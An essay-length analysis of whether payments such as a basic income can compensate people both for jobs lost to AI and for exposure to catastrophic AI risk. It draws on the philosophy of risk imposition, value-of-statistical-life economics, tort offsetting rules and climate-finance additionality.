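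The trap is also a poor analogy for a worldwide catastrophe. Ruth could avoid a trap by taking another path, but she can't avoid a catastrophe by changing jobs or moving to Texas. If the annual risk is 0.1%, she can still do everything she could before, but with the same added danger whatever she chooses. We could say she has lost all her safe options or none of them. With a risk that small, I doubt her choices have narrowed much.

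Rowe argues that neither a believed risk nor a real chance of harm is itself a harm. In one example, Beth loads a blank into a revolver, thinking it is a bullet, and fires at Adam. She believes there is a one in six chance that she will kill him, but the risk exists only in her mind, so it can't take away any of Adam's options. In another example, the chance is real. Beth points a loaded gun at Adam and connects it to a machine that will draw one of twenty numbered balls and fire the gun if it draws number 13. Someone who looks after Adam's interests, and who knows from a perfect prediction that number 13 won't come up, would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Rowe concludes that the chance itself wasn't harming Adam.

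The example depends on a perfect prediction, which nobody has about AI. Without one, Adam's guardian would rightly pay a good deal to stop the draw. Rowe replies that the risk then exists only relative to what people know, as in the earlier example of the revolver with the blank. That reply may settle whether to call the risk a harm, but not whether Beth should pay for what she did.

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues instead that making someone a target damages that person's dignity, a core interest by Perry's own standards, even if the person never learns of it. But her argument is mainly about people who endanger others because they want to hurt them. She says that reckless or negligent people may damage dignity too, but leaves open which risks do so. AI developers want to avoid a catastrophe, so they are at most in this less certain group.

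Perry, Bowen and Rowe seem to me to have the stronger argument about unnoticed risks, but their conclusion is narrower than it sounds. In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) distinguishes the idea that a risk in itself makes someone's life worse from the idea that it has harmful consequences for her. If Ruth lies awake worrying about AI, or decides not to have children because of it, the danger has harmed her in an ordinary way, and she could have a claim that the girl in Azerbaijan didn't.

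### Paying without having done harm

Even if exposure to risk isn't a harm, imposing it could still violate a right or require compensation. Perry himself thinks people can have a right not to be endangered, based on their interest in avoiding the injury that might follow. A developer could therefore violate Ruth's right without harming her. David McCarthy, whom Rowe cites, argues that people who impose risks can owe compensation even if they harm nobody. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend McCarthy's theory against objections that Perry and Arthur Ripstein made to similar ideas.

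Courts face a practical version of this question when people sue over a defective product before it has injured them, as the owner of a car with faulty brakes might. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, reports that courts are still deeply divided over such cases after decades of hearing them. She would reject the claims because she thinks that neither concern for overall welfare nor concern for justice supports them.

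That is a reasonable rule for the brakes, partly because the owner can sue later if they fail. Bowen imagines a woman who doesn't mind whether she avoids an injury or suffers it and gets enough money to make up for it. It would seem odd for her to object to the risk of that injury. She is much like someone with good insurance who parks on a busy street. Ruth's case is very different, because no payment could make up for her death. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be nobody left to pay or collect, and in that case a rule of waiting for the damage would mean never paying.

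On Perry's account, someone can do harm without being at fault. He also counts a model as harmed if a kidnapper keeps her from a beauty contest that she would have won, so he would probably count the loss of Ruth's salary as a harm. If Mill's account of competition is also right, then, oddly, Ruth's job loss was a harm but not a wrong, and the risk was at most a wrong. A developer that paid only for what both harmed and wronged people would owe her nothing for either.

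Both parts of that rule are open to doubt. McCarthy denies that compensation always requires harm. In an example Lomasky took from Joel Feinberg, a backpacker who broke into a cabin to save his life had to pay the owner, even though he had done nothing wrong. Ruth might have a good claim on either ground, but establishing one claim would not establish the other.

Someone who accepts Scheuerman's conclusion and extends it to AI can reject the charge of confusion. On this view, no debt for the risk exists until something goes wrong, so a basic income for people who lose their jobs would leave no such debt unpaid. But a developer that took this position couldn't also advertise the income as payment for the risk, because it would be saying that it doesn't yet owe anything for the risk.

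### When money is the wrong remedy

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why we shouldn't let people violate each other's rights whenever they pay full compensation. Part of his answer is that allowing this would make people afraid. If anyone could break Ruth's arm as long as they paid her afterward, she would worry even if nobody ever did it, and nobody would pay her for the worry.

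He also thinks that compensation after the fact gives the payer too good a deal. Suppose Ruth would accept a certain danger for no less than $3,000, and exposing her to it is worth $10,000 to a developer. If the developer exposes her first and then pays her $3,000, she is no better off than before, and the developer keeps the other $7,000. If the developer had to ask her first, she might hold out for $6,500. Full compensation is therefore less than she could have got if she had been free to refuse.

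Death is a harder case. Nozick points out that if nobody can compensate for an injury, a rule that lets people cause it only if they pay compensation effectively forbids it.

Risk is a problem for a theory like Nozick's, because almost everything we do has some tiny chance of killing somebody. He considers prohibiting risky acts, allowing them if the people actually hurt are compensated, or allowing them if everyone exposed is compensated. Paying everyone $3,000 would be an example of the last option. Nozick observes that recipients could pool these payments to help whoever was eventually hurt. Pooling would work for a chemical plant that might injure ten people in a town of 10,000, but not if the accident killed the whole town.

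He offers no exact formula for choosing between these policies. He is generally more willing to allow a risky act with compensation when getting everyone's consent would be very difficult, and more willing to prohibit it when people would be afraid even though they expected to be paid. Both considerations apply to AI, because nobody could negotiate with eight billion people and many of them are afraid. Compensation also couldn't reach them if they died. I think the second consideration weighs more, because the difficulty of asking for consent is a weak excuse for imposing a loss that no payment can repair.

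Nozick adds that we must sometimes compensate people for stopping them from doing something risky. If the public bans an epileptic man from driving because he might have a seizure, it should make up for the disadvantage, since driving is an ordinary part of most people's lives. He thinks no compensation is owed for banning people from playing Russian roulette on others without their consent, or for banning unusual and dangerous manufacturing processes. Building superintelligence looks much more like such a process than like driving. On this reasoning, a government that stopped a developer from building it would probably not owe the company anything.

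In "Theories of Compensation" (1989), Goodin distinguishes compensation that gives people other means to the same ends from compensation that helps them pursue different ends. If a lorry wrecks Ruth's car, a similar car lets her go on visiting her brother. If the lorry kills her brother, a large sum of money might let her travel the world, and in time she might be as contented as before, but she could no longer visit him and would be living a different life. Goodin thinks the second kind of compensation is inferior, and that governments should be reluctant to impose losses that they can compensate for only in this way.

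A wage replacement mostly gives Ruth other means to the same ends, since she can go on paying off her house. The $3,000 for the risk can only serve different ends, such as a holiday each year, because she can't use it to make her own death in a catastrophe noticeably less likely. Somebody would have to make the systems safer or stop running them to protect what she actually cares about.

In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others. He makes an exception if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ruth and her neighbour endanger each other by driving, but both of them can get to work. AI developers also endanger Ruth, but she doesn't endanger them in return and has no comparable freedom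 to do so.

Hansson's standard leaves some room for money. A generous income, along with better medicine, could help AI development work to Ruth's advantage, much as Bostrom's expected gain would. But the system must also be equitable, and it would be hard to call it equitable if a few companies chose the level of danger for everybody, even if they paid well. Wilkins, in *Experts Growing Worried About World in Which AI Takes Your Job*, complains more bluntly that the executives who support basic income propose neither slower development nor democratic ownership. He calls the monthly cheque "hush money" for a future they are building "without our consent". Wilkins is writing about jobs, but his point about consent is more convincing when applied to catastrophe, because Mill can explain why people don't need Ruth's permission to compete with her but not why they wouldn't need it to risk her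 life.

### Whether everyone would have to stop

Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines the objection that a right against risk would rule out all ordinary activities. Nobody could drive to the shops, for example, because they might hit someone. Holm considers two replies. The first is that a risk violates rights only above some threshold. The second is that people may infringe the right when they have good enough reasons, provided they compensate those they expose to the risk.

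A threshold that allows driving need not allow a 0.1% annual risk of killing everyone. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 6,700. A 0.1% risk is one in 1,000, so it would endanger the average person nearly seven times as much as all the world's driving combined. If the true risk from AI were one in ten million a year, a threshold might allow it, and Ruth's objection would largely disappear. People with the same moral principles may therefore disagree about whether money is acceptable because they disagree about the size of the risk.

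Whether it is wrong to impose a risk may also depend on how abnormal the harm would be, rather than how probable it is. Martin Smith distinguishes the two in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*. When a careful driver in a sound car hits someone, we expect to find a special explanation, such as a burst tyre. If an AI developer couldn't say what would have to go unusually wrong for its system to cause a disaster, its conduct would look worse than the driver's, even at the same probability. A right against risk based on abnormality could therefore forbid some dangerous work without also forbidding ordinary activities such as driving.

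Holm's other solution is to let developers impose a risk as long as they compensate people, which seems to make the $3,000 relevant after all. A principle that required Ruth to refuse the money while the developers carried on would be a poor one, since she would face the same danger with $3,000 less.

But she can take the money without agreeing that it settles the matter. Suppose a landlord takes $100 off a tenant's monthly rent because the staircase is dangerous. The tenant has every reason to accept, and the discount may be fair payment for each month she has to use the stairs, but the landlord still has to repair them. If he cancelled the repairs because she had accepted the discount, he would be making a mistake that a larger discount couldn't correct. On this view, developers would make the same mistake if they treated their payment as settling the matter, even if they paid the $3,000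 separately from the $24,000 and labelled it correctly.

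## What the risk would cost if it were priced

The $3,000 a year that Ruth billed for the risk was made up. Even people who think money can't settle the matter may want to know whether a realistic figure is closer to $30 or $300,000, because a basic income of $12,000 a year would easily cover the first but only a small fraction of the second. Economists have a standard way to price small risks of death, but it fails for large ones.

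### The price of a small risk

Ruth's brother gets an extra $2 an hour for working on steep roofs, which comes to $1,000 a year. Suppose the steep roofs add one in 10,000 to his chance of dying that year. If 10,000 roofers took the same deal, they would be paid an extra $10 million in total, and about one of them would die from the added risk. Economists call this $10 million the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is the money people accept or pay for a small change in their risk of death, divided by that change. The brother accepts small risks at this rate, though he would not sell his life for $10 million.

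The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reports that US agencies routinely value an average American's life at about $10 million or more when they write safety policies. For a small risk, the rule is

payment = probability of death × VSL.

A 1% risk therefore costs $100,000, or a little over eight years of payments at $12,000 a year. A 0.1% risk costs $10,000, less than one year's payments. The $3,000 on Ruth's bill would be the right price for a risk of 0.03%, about one in 3,300.

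These prices cover a single exposure, so developers who impose a new 0.1% risk every year owe another $10,000 every year. In the quiet decade described earlier, the wealth fund paid Ruth $400, but developers would have owed her about $100,000 for the risk. The $61 a year from the illustrative Windfall Clause would pay for an annual risk of about one in 164,000.

The price is lower if the catastrophe is further away. Jones lowers the value of a 40-year-old's life from $10 million to $7.5 million if the catastrophe would come in ten years, because she would then lose 30 years of life instead of 40. A 1% risk would still cost $75,000 per person. At the full $100,000 each, the total for 340 million Americans would be $34 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year.

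### How likely a catastrophe is

Nobody knows what probability to put into the rule. In a survey published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets to estimate the existential risk from AI. According to Jones, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. These answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Jones starts from 1% over roughly the next decade, which he considers conservative. He also tries values from 0% to 2%, and in a separate exercise from 0% to 10%.

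Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the survey in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He lists several biases that might distort the answers, including overconfidence, the wording of the questions, and overrating dangers that come easily to mind. He also quotes Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complains that many of the questions take an existential-risk perspective and would prefer a careful analysis of the relevant risks. Another critic he quotes, the author and researcher Weiss-Blatt, calls the work part of a "well-funded panic campaign".

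The gap between 5% and 10% is a better reason to doubt the survey than who paid for it, since researchers with a firm estimate shouldn't double it when asked a slightly different question. Under the VSL rule, that difference alone would raise the payment to Ruth from $500,000 to $1 million. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% would offer her $10,000. But multiplying by the VSL is no longer a safe way to work out what she would need when the risk is as high as 5% or 10%.

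### Why the rule fails for large risks

The rule doesn't work for every risk. It implies that Ruth would accept certain death for $10 million, but she wouldn't, because she can only spend the money if she survives. Each extra dollar also does less for her than the one before. The first $10,000 might pay off her debts, but once she has received $1 million, another $10,000 would hardly change her life.

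Suppose c is what she spends in a year and u(c) is how good that year is for her, counting death as zero. A payment that raises her spending by x every year for the rest of her life compensates her for a one-off risk p if

(1 − p) × u(c + x) = u(c).

The left side is the value of her life with both the payment and the risk, and the right side is its value with neither. If her present spending is c = 1 and u(c) = 6 − 1/c, her life now scores 5. A small increase in spending raises that score by the same amount, so a year of life is worth five times her yearly spending. If she spends her whole $48,000 salary, ignoring tax, a year is worth $240,000 and 40 years are worth $9.6 million, close to the official VSL.

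Solving the equation for x gives

x = 5p / (1 − 6p).

Ruth's spending would have to rise by about 5% to compensate her for a 1% risk of dying, which is close to what the simple rule predicts. A 10% risk would require a rise of 125%, and no sum would be enough for a risk of one in six. Her score stays below 6 however rich she becomes, so with a one in six chance of dying, even unlimited wealth would give her an expected score of at most 5/6 × 6 = 5, which she already has.

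The limit depends on the shape of the curve. Many economists use logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of spending adds the same amount to the score, however rich someone is. With the same starting values, u(c) = 5 + ln c, and the required rise is

x = e^(5p / (1 − p)) − 1.

This is finite for any risk short of certain death, but it can be enormous. The table gives the payments Ruth would need every year for life to compensate her for a one-off risk.

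| One-off risk | Simple VSL rule | Curve with a ceiling | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,550 | $2,490 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $17,100 | $14,400 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $60,000 | $35,700 |
| 15% | $36,000 | $360,000 | $68,000 |
| One in six | $40,000 | No sum is enough | $82,500 |
| 50% | $120,000 | No sum is enough | $7.1 million |

For risks up to 1%, the choice of column makes little difference. At 10%, the simple rule would give Ruth less than half the amount she needs according to the curve with a ceiling.

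Some evidence counts against the ceiling. Lashkari cites studies in which people with 10% more income have a VSL about 5% to 10% higher. He combines this with the value of a year of life to estimate how quickly extra money loses its value. On the scale economists use, where the logarithmic curve is 1 and the curve with a ceiling is 2, his estimate is about 0.3 to 0.8. A curve in that range has no ceiling, so some sum would compensate for any risk short of certain death. At 0.5, for example, a 10% risk would require about $30,400 a year.

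But these studies estimate VSL from people's choices about small risks at today's incomes, so they are weak evidence about whether an extra $360,000 a year would persuade anyone to accept a 15% chance of dying. It is therefore uncertain whether an absolute limit exists, though all three curves imply that large risks cost more than the simple rule suggests.

### One payment for lost wages and risk

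Suppose Ruth loses a payroll job that paid $48,000 a year and finds another job that pays $28,000. A basic income of $12,000 brings her total to $40,000, which is still $8,000 less than before. If a developer says that the $12,000 also compensates her for the risk of catastrophe, it is counting the same dollars twice, because all of them have already gone towards replacing her lost pay.

Ruth's neighbour also earned $48,000 but keeps her job, so the whole $12,000 can count as compensation for the risk. If the payments last for life, they would compensate her for a one-off risk of up to about 3.8% on the curve with a ceiling. The same payments could therefore fully compensate the neighbour for a 1% risk and leave Ruth uncompensated for it, even though both women face the same danger and only Ruth lost pay.

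This assumes that Ruth should get back all her lost pay. If a fair wage insurance scheme would replace only half of it, she would have $2,000 left over as compensation for the risk, which is nearly enough if the risk is 1%. If Mill is right that nobody owes her anything for losing to a competitor, the whole $12,000 might count as compensation for the risk. But a developer that argued this way would have to stop presenting the payment as an answer to job loss.

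A bigger payment could cover both lost pay and the risk. Ruth needs $20,000 to replace her pay and about $2,550 for a 1% risk, or $22,550 in total. With her new salary, she would have $50,550, which is 5.3% more than she used to spend. Paying $22,550 to all 340 million Americans would cost about $7.7 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of US output. Paying everyone only the $2,550 for the risk would cost about $870 billion. If ten million people had each lost $20,000 in pay, replacing it would cost another $200 billion.

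With Ruth in her new job, the $40,000 income that Bostrom and colleagues imagine would replace the $20,000 a year she lost and leave another $20,000, enough to compensate her for a one-off risk of about 5.6%. If she found no work, she would lose $48,000 a year, so the $40,000 would leave nothing for the risk. For a 10% risk, she would need $80,000 a year with the new job and $108,000 without it.

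In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) discusses redistribution as a response to the possibility that people can no longer live by selling their labour. He later prices catastrophic risk separately, using the same $100,000 figure, and doesn't subtract one from the other.

### Growth and longer life as payment

AI could also compensate Ruth without anyone sending her a cheque, by making the whole economy richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept in exchange for that growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life at about $250,000, or about six times the average American's annual consumption of around $40,000.

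Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g,

where δ is the yearly risk, v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, and g is growth. At first, 1% × 6 is 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when v reaches 10. On the logarithmic curve this takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance that everyone dies along the way is one in three. On a curve with a ceiling like the one used for Ruth, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of 4%.

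If the yearly risk is 2%, people shouldn't run AI at all on either curve, because 2% × 6 is 12%. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the answer changes. A developer and a critic who accept everything else in this model but differ by one percentage point on annual risk could disagree about whether to run AI for decades or shut it down today.

His second model has a single risk at the start, and without AI the economy keeps growing at 2%. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. Curvature measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, and a curvature of 1.01 is almost the same as logarithmic utility.

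| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% in the middle column corresponds to Ruth's one in six. Jones values a year of life at six times consumption instead of five, which would make the limit one in seven if the economy didn't grow without AI. But people can expect to get richer even without AI, so they have less to gain from taking the risk, and the limit halves to one in 14.

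Jones finds the logarithmic results hard to accept. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he said there was "no way" he would take a one in three chance of killing everyone. His limits on acceptable risk in the talk were 2% at a curvature of 2 and 0.5% at a curvature of 3, both lower than in his working paper.

The last column is very different because it compares years of life lost with years gained. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years would lose their value to Ruth more slowly than extra television sets would. Bostrom's life-expectancy figures support a similar conclusion, and here too a basic income would matter mainly because it could buy the medicine.

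### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025) instead considers how much a country should spend to make the catastrophe less likely. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk from AI over two decades, that comes to $5,000 each per year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

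They should pay that much only if the spending works. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, and no amount of money can eliminate more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was small or the spending did little to reduce it.

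This budget doesn't measure the price of Ruth's exposure. With a risk of 0.1% and Jones's other main assumptions, the best amount to spend on prevention is zero, but Ruth would still bear a risk priced at $10,000. In the main example, after the country has spent nearly a sixth of its income on prevention for ten years, the remaining 0.67% risk would still cost $67,000 per person under the simple rule. In 2026 Jones said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion a year on safety. That is about $290 a year per American, far less than a basic income, and if it worked it could reduce the danger more than a basic income would.

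### What the VSL leaves out

The roofers who accept $2 an hour are the ones who find $2 enough. A roofer who would want $5 takes other work, so his preference doesn't affect the going rate. A price based on people who were free to refuse may therefore be too low for many people who, like Ruth, could not refuse.

The price also depends on whether Ruth pays to remove the risk or is paid to accept it. On the curve with a ceiling, she would pay at most $16,000 a year to remove a 10% risk, because she has only $48,000 to spend, but she would need $60,000 to accept it. For a 1% risk, the two figures are close, about $2,290 and $2,550. Jones's $100,000 is what someone would pay to avoid a danger. If Ruth has a right not to be endangered, the developer should use the higher figure, which is what she would need to accept the risk.

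In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones also suggests that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. A chief executive with a logarithmic curve might sincerely think $35,700 a year was fair compensation for exposing Ruth to a 10% risk, when she needed $60,000.

Jones adds that poorer people may be more willing to gamble, because an extra thousand dollars means more to them. On the curve with a ceiling, someone who spends half as much as Ruth would accept a 1% risk for about $500 a year, roughly a fifth of Ruth's price. If prices were set this way worldwide, a developer could pay much less to endanger the girl in Azerbaijan than to endanger Ruth. Agencies avoid some of this problem within the United States by using one figure for the average American. A single world price would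 avoid it too, but at $100,000 for each of eight billion people, a 1% risk would cost $800 trillion. That is about eight years of world output, at $100 trillion a year.

The VSL also treats deaths as separate events. If each of eight billion people had an independent 1% chance of dying, about 80 million would die and the rest would survive. A 1% chance of everyone dying together has the same expected number of deaths, and so the same price. Jones admits that his 2023 model treats these cases alike and that many people feel they differ. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. When the brother works on a steep roof, he knows that his family would survive him and could use his savings. A catastrophe that killed everyone would take his family and all future generations too. In Jones's 2025 paper, giving some weight to just one future generation,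 the same size as today's population, raises the best prevention budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Some catastrophes might not kill anybody. Lashkari mentions the possibility of mass unemployment, concentrated power and the loss of fulfilment through work. The VSL can't price any of these, since it only measures what people will trade for a chance of staying alive. If mass unemployment counted as a catastrophe, a basic income would compensate for part of it. That would help the case for a single payment a little, but it wouldn't reduce the price of the danger to Ruth's life.

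Irreversibility matters because people may learn more about the danger if they wait. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, and a year of testing would reveal which. A developer that launched today would impose an average risk of about 10%, and Ruth would need roughly $60,000 a year to compensate her for it. If the developer tested first, it could launch the system and pay her $240 a year if the risk was 0.1%, or abandon the system if the risk was 20%. The VSL puts a price on the risk of launching today, but it doesn't show that testing first could avoid most of that risk.

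The testing might also be impossible or inconclusive. Lashkari raises the possibility that people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, and would judge each choice by the worst probability they consider plausible. Ruth would then plan for 20% instead of the average. On the curve with a ceiling, no payment could compensate her unless better evidence ruled out the 20% figure.

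## When one payment is counted against two obligations

A developer that gave Ruth $12,000 a year could tell Congress that the money replaces lost wages and tell its critics that the same money compensates for the risk. Other payers have tried much the same thing. American courts have to decide when someone who wronged a person can subtract the benefits he also gave her from the damages he owes. Governments have argued for years about whether development aid to poor countries can also count as climate aid.

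### What a wrongdoer may subtract

The American rule comes from section 920 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law of civil wrongs that many courts follow. When a wrongful act both harms and benefits someone, a court may reduce her damages by the value of the benefit, but only if the act benefited the same interest it harmed, and only as far as the reduction is fair.

Porat and Posner (2014), in *Offsetting Benefits*, give several of the Restatement's examples. In one, a patient asks a surgeon to examine her ear but not to operate. He operates anyway, which hurts, but the operation spares her pain later. If a court put the pain he caused at $50,000 and the pain he prevented at $20,000, he would owe her $30,000. In another, a man unlawfully locks someone up for two weeks, and newspapers pay the victim large sums for the story. The man can't subtract any of that money from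 the damages he owes for pain, humiliation and physical harm, because it didn't benefit the interests he harmed.

A basic income serves Ruth's economic interests, while a catastrophe threatens her life. Under this rule, a developer that owed her for both harms could set the income against her lost wages but not against her exposure to the risk. The exposure isn't an economic loss just because economists can put a dollar price on it, since courts put a dollar price on pain too. In 1953 a Pennsylvania court refused to reduce the damages a defendant owed a telephone repairman who could no longer do his job after a road accident, even though his employer had moved him to a desk job at a higher salary.

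The answer is less clear if the money makes Ruth safer. During an epidemic that an AI system had helped to start, a basic income might let her stay at home instead of taking a job among infected people. A share of computing power might help to defend her local hospital against a cyberattack. Both would improve the safety that the developer had endangered, but the developer could subtract only the value of that improvement from what it owed her for the risk. If $12,000 a year cut her annual risk of death from 0.10% to 0.09%, the developer could subtract only $1,000, at a VSL of $10 million. And if the whole $12,000 went on replacing her lost pay, as in the earlier double-counting example, none of it would be left for protection.

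The developer has a better argument if it provides medical benefits rather than income. Bexis (2019), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, found two 2013 rulings in cases where patients said a drug had injured them and its maker hadn't warned them properly. In both cases, a federal court in Florida refused to exclude evidence of the medical harm the patient would have suffered without the drug. Neither ruling settled how much the maker could subtract from the damages. But if "health is health", as Bexis argues, a developer whose AI cured Ruth's heart disease could ask a court to count the years of life she gained against the years it had put at risk.

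Ruth could object that she never asked for the cure. The Restatement warns against letting a wrongdoer force a benefit on someone. Bexis answers that patients take medicines because they want what the medicines do, but a developer couldn't say the same about people who never chose to have AI developed. Still, the ear patient had refused an operation, and the surgeon got some credit for it. Courts disagree about cases like hers. In 1997 a California court considered an operation that cured a patient's stomach ulcer but gave her a bone disease. It held that she could recover for all the harm from the operation because the surgeon had not told her about some of the risks.

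### Doubts about the same-interest test

Porat and Posner think that the test "cannot be sustained", because courts never say clearly what an interest is and don't apply the test consistently. For example, Porat and Posner say that when a doctor's negligence leads to the birth of a child the parents had tried not to conceive, most courts subtract the emotional rewards of parenthood from the cost of raising the child, although emotional and financial interests are plainly different. The Arizona Supreme Court allowed this in *University of Arizona Health Sciences Center v. Superior Court* (1983), and observed that only a distinct minority of cases gave parents the full cost without a deduction.

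Porat and Posner would look at the cost to society instead. If an act does someone $100 of harm and $80 of good, and affects nobody else, its net cost is $20. A wrongdoer who has to pay $100 will be too cautious, and the victim will end up better off than if nothing had happened. They would therefore subtract the benefit if it is a real gain, not money that somebody else has lost, and if the wrongdoing made it more likely. Suppose a careless driver injures a woman on her way to the airport, and the plane she misses crashes. The driver gets no credit for saving her life, because a road accident is just as likely to make someone miss a safe flight and catch a doomed one.

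This approach would help a developer claim credit for cures, but not for a tax-funded basic income. If taxpayers send Ruth $12,000, she gains only what they lose. A cure for heart disease is a net gain, because nobody else has to fall ill for Ruth to recover. But the second condition could greatly reduce the credit for a cure. If the developer's wrong was to skip six months of safety tests, it could count only the benefit of getting the cure six months sooner.

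Another of Porat and Posner's points favours developers. The law rarely makes people pay for benefits they didn't request, partly because whoever provides the benefit should bargain with them first. A painter, for example, shouldn't be able to paint a stranger's house and then send her the bill. That reason is much weaker when the two sides could not have bargained, as with drivers and the people they injure, or a developer and everyone it puts at risk. In such cases Porat and Posner think it right to measure both the harm and the benefit and award the difference.

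### Payments from somebody else

Under a separate rule, help from third parties doesn't reduce what the wrongdoer owes, even if it covers the whole loss. *State-Provided Special Education and Therapy* (1997) quotes this rule from section 920A of the Restatement. Suppose Ruth's brother falls because another firm put up its scaffolding carelessly, and his health insurer pays the $30,000 hospital bill. That firm still owes the $30,000, though the insurer may be entitled to recover its money.

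The rule also protects gifts. In *Arambula v. Wells*, a California court asked why relatives or strangers would give to an injured person if the gift only reduced what the wrongdoer owed. The court wanted to encourage private charity, and thought that subtracting a gift from the damages would leave the victim worse off than if nobody had helped.

By this reasoning, a developer could not subtract a basic income that Congress funded from general taxation, because taxpayers would be the third party. Money from the developer itself is different, because a defendant's own payment "toward his tort liability" reduces that liability, according to a Restatement comment that a Vermont court relied on. The court applied the same logic to medical bills that a defendant had written off, since otherwise the defendant would in effect pay twice. A developer that donated shares to a public fund, and stated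 beforehand that part of the dividend was for the risk, would have a fair claim to credit for that part. A special tax on AI firms falls in between, because the firms supply the money but Congress decides what it is for.

### Money that was supposed to be new

Climate finance has no judge to decide such questions. In 1970 the United Nations endorsed a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income as official development assistance, meaning grants and cheap loans to help poorer countries develop. The UN climate convention of 1992 called for "new and additional" money for climate action. Rich countries repeated those words in Copenhagen in 2009, when they promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020.

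*Additionality* is the requirement that money for one obligation come on top of money already owed for another. *Seeing Double* (Hattle, 2023), a study for the charity CARE Denmark, explains that this matters for climate aid because climate change adds to the costs poor countries already face. If a donor takes money from clinics to build a sea wall, the country still needs the clinics, and people in poor health are less able to cope with a flood.

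The governments never agreed how to measure additionality. UNCTAD's *Restoring trust in the climate finance regime* (2026), a report from the UN's trade and development body, describes four definitions in use. Fourteen parties to the convention, including Germany, count all funding that they newly commit or pay out during the year. Others count money above an earlier level of development finance, usually the 2009 level. Three countries count only what they give above the 0.7% target, and Portugal counts money from a separate climate and environment fund.

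Suppose a country with a national income of $1 trillion gave $4 billion in aid in 2009 and now gives $6 billion, including $3 billion for climate projects. By Germany's definition, all $3 billion is additional. Measured against total aid in 2009, at most $2 billion is additional, because aid has grown by only that much. Measured against the target of giving 0.7% of national income, none of it is, because the country would have to give $7 billion in aid before anything counted as additional.

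Hattle applied the last two baselines to the $295 billion of public climate finance that 23 rich countries reported for 2011 to 2020. The first row of the table shows what would happen if every country used Germany's definition, and isn't one of Hattle's results.

| Baseline | Additional climate finance, 2011–2020 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None: all new funding counts | $295 billion | 100% |
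| Each country's development finance in 2009 | $141 billion | 48% |
| 0.7% of national income | $20 billion | 7% |

Hattle calls the 2009 test weak and the 0.7% test strong, but some countries did better on the strong test. The Netherlands gave about $5 per resident a year above the 0.7% target and almost nothing above its 2009 level, because it had been generous in 2009 and then cut back. By contrast, all of Switzerland's climate finance was above its 2009 level, although it never reached 0.7%.

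The totals also depend on inflation and on what counts as development finance. UNCTAD estimates that finance from rich countries, including loans on near-commercial terms, rose by $160 billion between 2009 and 2023. After inflation, the rise was $86 billion. Without aid to Ukraine and donors' spending on refugees in their own countries, the rise was about $13 billion.

Critics also dispute how much the money is worth to the countries that receive it. According to NRDC, an American environmental group, reported climate finance came to $115.9 billion in 2022, including $21.9 billion of private investment. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* estimates the true value of that year's finance at $28–35 billion. Oxfam also objects that donors provided almost 70% of it as loans. This is a separate problem from relabelling, since a loan can be entirely new and still be worth far less than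 a gift of the same size. Similarly, a developer providing universal basic compute might claim to have given Ruth $1,000 of computing time that cost $200 to supply and that she could resell for $300.

### One project with two purposes

Donors reply that a single project can serve both aims. A solar-powered pump may raise a farmer's income, replace a diesel engine and get her crops through a drought. If donors had to give each project only one label, they might stop designing projects that do several things well. The United States has told the UN climate body that it is desirable for countries to use different definitions of climate finance.

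UNCTAD concedes that a clear line between development and climate projects is next to impossible to draw, and that nobody can observe how much aid a country would have given without its climate promise. A government that had been planning to cut aid may seem to have diverted money when it actually added some. Some of the relabelling was also probably accurate. Donors classed 58% of their renewable energy finance as climate-related in 2009 and 85% in 2023, and the higher figure is surely nearer the truth.

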